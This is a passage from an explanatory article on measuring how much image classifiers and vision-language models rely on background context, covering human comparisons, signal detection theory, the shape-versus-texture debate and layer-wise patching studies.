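| Faster R-CNN | 3.5–4.5° | 42.9 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 14.2 |
| People | 7–9° | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 | −6.7 | 18.4 | 11.7 |
| CRTNet | 3.5–4.5° | 76.6 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 10.7 | 25.5 | 36.2 |

At a neutral accuracy of 38.9%, CATNet's swing is 20 points larger than people's, entirely because helpful context raises its accuracy more. A mismatched scene harmed both about equally. Comparing them on objects of the same size would have made people appear to be harmed more than CATNet (23.2 points against 14.4), because people's neutral accuracy was 62.0% at that size. Faster R-CNN has a smaller swing than people, so networks don't always depend on context more than people do.

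Even the difference in how much context helps people and these networks is doubtful. Pasting hurts people's performance more than the networks', perhaps because people notice wrong sizes and hard edges. With the original photographs, context added 28 points for people and 34 for CATNet. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the two gains are indistinguishable.

Bomatter and colleagues emphasise instead how closely a model's scores follow people's across 12 conditions. Their model, CRTNet, has a correlation of 0.89, but so does a version that classifies from the cropped object alone, so the correlation is poor evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do. They warn that a completely fair comparison between models and people is close to impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. None of these studies includes a recent VLM.

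### Better sight or better guesses

A fitting scene might help people see an object, or it might only help them guess that it is there. In a well-known 1982 experiment, Biederman and colleagues gave people the name of an object, showed them a scene and asked whether the object was in it. People did better when the object suited the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, objected that people might only have been guessing. Someone who reads "mug" and then glimpses a kitchen may say yes without having seen a mug.

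Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, the times a person says yes when the object is absent. Here is an invented example.

| | Yes when present (hits) | Yes when absent (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting scene | 80% | 40% |
| Mismatched scene | 60% | 20% |

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell present from absent, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to say yes:

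d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. In the fitting scene, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and in the mismatched scene it is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09, so the person sees equally well in both. The criterion is −0.29 in the fitting scene and +0.29 in the mismatched one, which means the fitting scene made the person more willing to say yes.

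If the researcher averages the false alarms and uses 30% for both scenes, sensitivity becomes 1.37 in the fitting scene and 0.78 in the mismatched one, and a pure guessing habit looks like better sight. Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020) say in *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* that the 1982 analysis made this mistake.

Hollingworth and Henderson first repeated the original result. When they controlled for people's readiness to say yes, the advantage for objects that fit the scene disappeared. In one version, where people learned the object's name only after seeing the scene, they did better with objects that didn't belong in it.

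A different remedy is to make the scene useless for guessing in every condition. In a later study, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, Hollingworth and Henderson asked people to choose between two examples of the same kind of object. If the choice were between two mugs, a kitchen would suit both equally, so it wouldn't help people guess which was right. People did no better when the object suited the scene.

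*The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer et al., 2021) explains that recent studies responded to this criticism by having people type the object's name instead of choosing from options. A guess from the scene is then usually wrong, because a farm might suggest a pig or a goose when the animal is a cow.

Leroy and colleagues asked people to name both the scene and the object after a brief look, then removed any trial in which one answer was right and the other was a wrong guess that fitted it. Accuracy was still higher for matching pairs (65%) than for mismatched ones (46%). The control is imperfect because it leaves in guesses that happened to be right. But the wrong guesses made up only about 6% of trials, and lucky guesses would have to be about three times as common to explain the 19-point difference.

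The advantage was 13 points when the object and the scene appeared in separate pictures side by side. A scene in another picture can't make an object's outline easier to find. Leroy and colleagues conclude that context acts later, by reducing the visual evidence a person needs before settling on an object that fits. On their account, the person combines a half-seen shape with the scene rather than seeing the object more clearly or guessing blindly.

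The dispute remains unresolved. Spaak, Peelen and de Lange (2022), in *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects*, tested 300 people online and found that fitting scenes made objects harder to perceive, even in a task designed to rule out bias. In *Expect the Unexpected*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, they describe this impairment as automatic rather than strategic. By contrast, Markov and Võ report that fitting scenes improve how well people represent an object's state. The tasks measure different things, and a scene could plausibly make an object easier to name while drawing attention away from its details.

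A difference in d′ doesn't by itself show that a cue changed what people saw. In the study of the child's grasp, Bianco and colleagues calculated d′ separately for trials in which the colour agreed with the intention and trials in which it didn't. Someone who answers by colour alone is always right in the agreeing trials and always wrong in the others, so their d′ differs enormously between the two. Their criterion stays the same because the colours favour both answers equally often. The results are consistent with this way of answering. Colour affected d′ even before the child had moved, when there was nothing to see, and it had no significant effect on the criterion.

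The safest way to check whether people or models are guessing from the background is to use answer options that the background doesn't help them choose between. For a mimed basketball shot, the options could be shooting, dribbling and passing, whether the background is a court or a living room. If accuracy is still higher with the court, guessing from the background can't be the reason.

### Matching the difficulty

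A tester can compare people with a model by making the target harder for people until both have the same neutral accuracy. In MIME, GPT-4o Mini scored 41.9% on blank backgrounds and had a swing of 29 points. The tester could try several levels of blur on the mimes, find the level at which people also score about 42% on blank backgrounds, and then show that version to new people on all three backgrounds. If their swing is also near 29 points, the model uses scenery about as much as people do when they see the movement equally badly. If their swing is only 10 points, the model relies on scenery more than people do.

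The tester should first check the items with people, using clear clips and no time limit, to make sure each has an agreed answer. The tester should then keep every item that passes, including those that become very hard when blurred. Dropping the hard ones would leave an easy set, like MIME's.

Every way of making a target harder to recognise has side effects. Pixelating only the hands leaves the room sharp, which makes the room the easier cue to use. A short exposure also favours the room, because people can recognise a setting in under a tenth of a second, as Wurm and Schubotz note, while an action takes time to unfold. Another option is to show the target from an awkward camera angle. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) included hard-to-recognise views of objects, and people again named objects better on fitting backgrounds.

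Using two of these methods shows whether the result depends on which one is chosen. The tester should also run the model on the degraded items, since models also shift towards context when the items are harder to see. When Seijdel and colleagues added visual noise to the object alone, the networks lost little accuracy if the scene fitted the object and a great deal if it didn't. If people and models are both tested at several levels of difficulty, the tester can plot swing against neutral accuracy for each and compare the two curves, without needing an exact match at any one point.

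People and models need the same question, the same options and the same instruction about whether to use the background. The answer format can change scores considerably. Kul and Wills's participants saw photographs for 50 milliseconds and got 71% right when they typed a name, while a different group got 86% right when they chose from nine options. If the tester wants both measures, people should type first and see the options afterwards, as they did in MIME.

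The rules for guessing have to be the same for people and models. Wurm and Schubotz let people answer "I don't know", but a model asked to pick an option nearly always picks one. A cautious person scores zero on items where the model guesses correctly, and also misses the chance to make a better guess from a helpful background. The simplest rule is that everyone must answer every item, with no penalty for wrong answers.

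Each person should see only one version of each target, because someone who clearly remembers the mime on the court would already know the answer in the living room. Wurm and Schubotz rotated the versions so that every three people covered the full set. This gave 440 answers per setting and standard errors of 2 to 3 points, which is precise enough to detect a swing of 10 points but not to compare two swings that differ by 5. The tester should resample people as well as targets when calculating the confidence interval. Otherwise, the result may hold only for the people who took part.

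A few people should also see the backgrounds without the target. *Context mitigates crowding*, a study of objects seen in peripheral vision, found that the surroundings alone were as informative to people as the object alone. If people can name the action from an empty basketball court about as often as the model can, the court is a good clue, and the model's success with it doesn't indicate a weakness specific to the model.

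## What a large change in accuracy shows

If two versions of the items differ only in the context cue, and accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, then the cue affected the model's answers. The tester can conclude this from the design alone, without a theory of how the model works.

A large change in accuracy has at least three possible explanations, so it doesn't show that the model gave the context too much weight.

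When changing the context causes a large change in accuracy, the model may be ignoring a target it can recognize. For example, it may be able to identify a mimed basketball shot from the movement but rely on the room instead. Or the model may be unable to recognize the target, in which case it is sensible to rely on the context. If it can't make out the movement, "basketball shot" is the best answer on a court. Such a model needs better recognition of movement, and training it to disregard backgrounds would remove its only useful evidence.

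The model may also react to an artifact of the edit, such as a hard edge, in which case the tester changed more than the cue. Controls like those in ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k mostly solve this problem by comparing pasted pictures with other pasted pictures. It is harder to tell a model that ignores the target from one that can't read it.

### Weighing the target against the context

A little probability theory shows why the size of the swing can't settle that question. Suppose a question has two options that are equally likely in advance. The target favours the correct option by some odds, and the context favours one of the options by some other odds. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply:

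odds for an answer = odds from the target × odds from the context.

This example assumes that the context favours one side 4 to 1 and that the model answers in proportion to its belief, so it gives an answer it considers 80% likely 80% of the time. An aligned cue multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 4, a misleading cue divides them by 4, and the neutral version leaves them unchanged. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent.

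| Evidence from the target | Neutral | Aligned | Misleading | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (none) | 50.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 to 1 | 80.0 | 94.1 | 50.0 | 44.1 |
| 9 to 1 | 90.0 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 28.1 |
| 99 to 1 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 96.1 | 3.6 |

With no evidence from the target, the model is right 80% of the time with an aligned cue and 20% with a misleading one, a swing of 60 points. With target evidence of 99 to 1, the swing is under 4 points. The model gives the context the same weight in every row, so the size of a swing does not by itself measure over-reliance. A small swing doesn't rule out over-reliance either, because a model that weights context heavily may still change few answers when the target is very clear.

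Models usually give their most likely answer instead of choosing answers in proportion to their probabilities. This increases the contrast between the rows, so accuracy would change by 100 points in the top row and zero in the bottom row.

The formula also assumes that the context doesn't change the evidence from the target. Gemini's descriptions of the mimes suggest that this isn't always true, since the concert hall seemed to change what the model reported about the arm movements.

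### Measuring over-reliance

It is fairer to compare models that have the same accuracy on the neutral version. In the 4-to-1 row, a model that scores 80% on the neutral version has a swing of 44 points. If it gave the context odds of only 2 to 1, its swing would be 22 points. When the target is equally hard for both models, a larger swing indicates that a model gives more weight to context. This is also the reason for blurring mimes until people do no better than the model.

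Comparing models with the same average neutral accuracy can still mislead, because they may reach it in different ways. Suppose the target gives a model no evidence in 40% of items and odds of 99 to 1 for the correct answer in the rest. The model's neutral accuracy is about 79%, close to the 80% in the table, but with the same 4-to-1 weight on context its swing is only 26 points instead of 44. Converting to log-odds doesn't fix this, since every row of the table then has a swing of 2.8, but the mixed set has one of 1.8.

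Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, matched difficulty item by item. They gave six VLMs pictures and sentences that disagreed, for example about the colour of a square. They made some pictures harder by shrinking or partly hiding the square, and some sentences harder by replacing a plain statement with a clue, such as that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They then measured each model's uncertainty from the picture alone and from the sentence alone, using entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

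All six models followed the sentence less often as it became more uncertain relative to the picture. A model's preference can be measured by its balance point, the difference in uncertainty at which it follows each source half the time. This difference is zero for a model with no preference. Simply counting answers would have ranked the preferences of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL in the wrong order. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often overall, but largely because the pictures were easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for pictures, since it kept following them even when the sentence was considerably easier.

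A tester could do the same for backgrounds by measuring the model's uncertainty on the neutral and background-only versions. The tester should also check that the model's answers on the neutral versions are right, because a model that is confidently wrong about the target would otherwise seem able to read it.

The most direct evidence that a model over-relies on context comes from cases where the context changes its answer about a target it is known to read correctly. The marked polygons come close to this, because a misleading mark led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give wrong answers to most of the questions it had answered correctly without cues. But the model may have been deferring to whoever placed the mark.

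One correct answer to the neutral version is weak evidence that a model can read the target. On four-option questions, a model that scores 75% probably knows the answers to about 67% and guesses another 8% correctly. It will often get those lucky items wrong on a second attempt, whatever the background. The tester should therefore select items that the model solves in several neutral runs with the options reordered, and use a fresh neutral run as the baseline.

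### The debate over shape and texture

Researchers have already debated these problems for tests in which an object's shape conflicts with its surface texture. Texture is part of the object, not its context, but the question of how to infer reliance from accuracy is the same.

The debate began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers. The researchers used software to make 1,280 conflict images, each showing one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each network could use both cues, at least before they were mixed. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose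 the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%.

These percentages depend heavily on how much of each cue the picture contains. The software had spread the texture over the background as well as the object. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background white and retested a ResNet-50 without changing the network. Its share of shape choices rose from 21% to 66%. When they also shrank the object to a quarter of its size, the same network's share reached 89%, though it then named either object in only 43% of the images.

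Backgrounds raise the same issue because they usually cover more of a picture than the target does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained a small ResNet on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

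### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic objection that conflict images measure which cue a network follows when cues disagree, but not how much it relies on each one.

Under the evidence-weighing formula, a model can follow one cue in nearly every conflict and still lose little accuracy when that cue is removed. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and that texture alone favours the right answer 999 to 1 and shape alone favours it 99 to 1 (these numbers are invented). When the two cues conflict, the model favours the answer that texture supports by about 10 to 1. If a tester removes the texture from ordinary pictures, accuracy is still 99%.

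Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that 20 people and three networks kept.

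| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the conflict images may have hidden this because the "textures" still contained pieces of outline. They also suspect the people in the 2018 study favoured shape partly because they answered by clicking icons that looked like silhouettes.

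The scoring was slightly stricter for the networks than for people. A network got credit only if it gave the right category more than half of its probability, while people only had to pick that category. Scoring the network by its top answer instead raises the 28% to 36%, which does not change the pattern.

A bigger problem is that the edits did unequal damage. By the researchers' own measures, a filter like the one they used left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle removed more information.

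### Matching the damage

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture with fixed, hand-designed measurements of its detail and calculated how well these measurements separate the categories:

separability = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories,

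damage = 1 − (separability after the edit ÷ separability before it).

Damage is zero if the categories remain as distinct as before, and approaches 1 as they merge. At equal damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when warping disrupted shape. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture, the opposite of the 2025 result.

The reversal may have come from their changes to the edits rather than from the matching. They used an ordinary blur in place of the edge-preserving filter, and smooth warping in place of shuffled squares. At fixed settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy with the blur (64%) than with the warping (72%), and four of the five CNNs showed that order. Burgert and colleagues had also tried the same kind of blur and found much the same pattern as with their filter, so the switch to warping is probably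 the main cause.

The damage scale is also questionable because it may overstate the damage from warping. Its measurements depend on where each detail lies in the picture, and warping moves details without necessarily making the object harder to recognise. A mild warp could therefore get the same damage score as a severe blur. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the edits and measurements they chose.

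Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often can't tell what the conflict images show. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 when naming the shape and only 0.29 when naming the texture.

They also object to reporting the result as a ratio. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture gets the same "shape bias" as one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture, although the first network can barely use either cue. Restricting the labels also distorts the result. If a network's top label is "rabbit" but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", its second-ranked label, "cat", is counted as its answer.

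Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows one cue at a time and scores how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images. But they picked categories and pictures in which networks could recognise the cues, which probably pulls an ordinary network towards an even split between shape and texture. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture.

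Recent papers disagree about whether ordinary CNNs depend most on local shape, most on texture, or about equally on both. They disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because their pictures contain or lose different amounts of each cue. There is no agreed scale for judging whether two different cues have been damaged equally, so it is safer to compare two models on the same edited pictures than to claim that one model relies more on the background than on the target.

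A cue-injection test already includes both kinds of experiment. The misleading version puts the context in conflict with the target, and going from the aligned version to the neutral one removes the context. The harm from misleading context and the help from aligned context are therefore measures of different things.

### Evidence from inside the network

A change in accuracy shows that a background affected a model's answers, but not where in the network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) trace the effect layer by layer in two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer.

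They run the network on two matched pictures, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they take the internal values at the positions the cue occupies, replace them with the values from the cue-free picture, and let the network finish. Then they calculate how much of the cue's effect the replacement undid:

share undone = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) ÷ (score with the cue − score without it).

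The score is the network's raw score for the class it originally chose. A share of 1 means the replacement had as much effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it had no effect. The share is measured separately at each layer.

Wang and Lu tested background cues in Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. In UrbanCars, they tested both backgrounds and nearby objects. In 86% to 93% of the picture pairs, the share undone fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three layers. This lock-in, as they call it, typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, much of the cue's effect was outside the positions the cue had occupied. In Waterbirds, the only positions outside the background are those of the bird and, in the transformer, the summary vector.

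This is a reason to be careful with heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter most. A heat map of a late layer may highlight the bird, but the values at the bird's position can already carry information about the water behind it.

Some of this loss of control is built into the networks. Late positions in a ResNet take in much of the picture, and in a Vision Transformer the replacement leaves out the summary vector. The depth at which lock-in occurs is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurs. Applying a correction before lock-in raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group in Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8% and lowered average accuracy by only half a point, although someone has to specify where the background is.

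Interpreting a change in accuracy depends on a good cue-free reference picture. In Waterbirds, the reference shows the same bird on the opposite background, such as water instead of land. This reverses the cue rather than removing it, so the measured effect combines losing the land with gaining the water. The test of nearby objects in UrbanCars isolates the cue better, because the researchers remove the object and restore the scenery behind it.

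Wang and Lu check that the target's pixels stay almost unchanged and inspect samples of 100 pairs by eye. They also keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the network's score by a set amount, so the lock-in rates describe only cues that mattered.

Even with a perfect reference, the method can't show whether the network was right to use the background. The background might affect the output through the same layers in a network that couldn't recognize the bird. Training a simple classifier on the model's internal values, as the V-JEPA-LM researchers did, is a more useful way to find out whether the model detects the target. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model can use it.

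### When context should count

Whether a large change in accuracy is a fault depends partly on the question. "What is the person's body doing?" is about the target alone. But the room is relevant to "What is probably happening here?", so using it to answer that question isn't a fault, and a model that ignored the room would give a worse answer.

What a large change in accuracy shows also depends on how reliable the context is. Hermann and colleagues define over-reliance as a model's reliance on a cue minus the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data, which will often use the cue to some extent. They trained networks on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background did so. As the background became more predictive, the accuracy gap between pictures with matching and mismatched backgrounds grew much more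 than it would for the best classifier, so the networks were giving the background more weight than its reliability justified. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour reduced this over-reliance.

Applying this standard requires knowing how well the cue predicted the answer in training, which testers rarely know for a VLM. The correlation may also differ once the model is in use. Suppose the target alone points to the right one of two options 70% of the time and the context does so 80% of the time. A model that weighs both correctly and picks the likelier option will side with the context whenever they conflict, because the context's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the target's are 7 to 3. It will be right 80% of the time. If the model is then used where the context is right only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used only the target would still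 score 70%. Following the context gives higher accuracy than using only the target as long as the context is right more than 70% of the time.

Useful cues also differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues found that, compared with networks for everyday photographs, networks for medical images tended to depend more on colour and networks for satellite images more on texture. A fix that reduces reliance on a cue in one field may therefore remove real evidence in another.

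Some context reflects another person's judgement. Ink beside a mole may mean that a doctor already found it suspicious. That makes the ink real evidence of melanoma, but a network that relies on it is repeating the doctor's judgement, so its prediction is of little use as a second opinion.

The harm an error could do matters too, but high stakes don't mean that a model should ignore context. Suppose a shape on a motorway looks 20 times more like a person than like debris, but debris is 100 times more common there. The odds of a person are then 1 to 5, so "debris" is the best single answer. A car should still brake if hitting a person is more than five times as bad as braking for nothing. The model gives context the correct weight in this example, but it would be a mistake to act on the most likely answer without considering the harm from each possible error. For high-stakes uses, the tester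 should record the model's probabilities and report errors on rare combinations separately, because an average over ordinary scenes will hide them.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What it supports | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is about equal in all the pasted versions but lower than on the originals | The editing did the damage, and the context made little difference | Remake the pictures with a different method |
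| Accuracy is near guessing in the neutral version, high with an aligned cue, and just as high with the background alone | The answers come from the background, and the model may be unable to read the target | Make the target larger or clearer and see whether the swing shrinks |
| A misleading cue turns items wrong that the model had solved repeatedly, and most of the new answers match the cue | The context overrides a target the model can read | Use other backgrounds, and add an instruction to ignore them |
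| A misleading cue lowers accuracy, but the suggested answer is no more common than in the neutral version | Clutter or damage to the target, not cue following | Use an equally busy background that suggests no answer |
| The swing is larger than that of people or another model with the same neutral accuracy | A heavier weight on context | Repeat at several levels of difficulty and compare item by item |
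| The swing is small and neutral accuracy is near 100% | The target outweighs the context, but the weight on context is unknown | Blur or shorten the target and run the test again |
| Accuracy is near guessing in every version | The model uses neither cue or can't handle the question | Ask the same question about ordinary pictures |
| The swing disappears when the instructions say to ignore the background | The model can read the target and had treated the context as fair evidence | Decide which instruction matches real use and test with that one |
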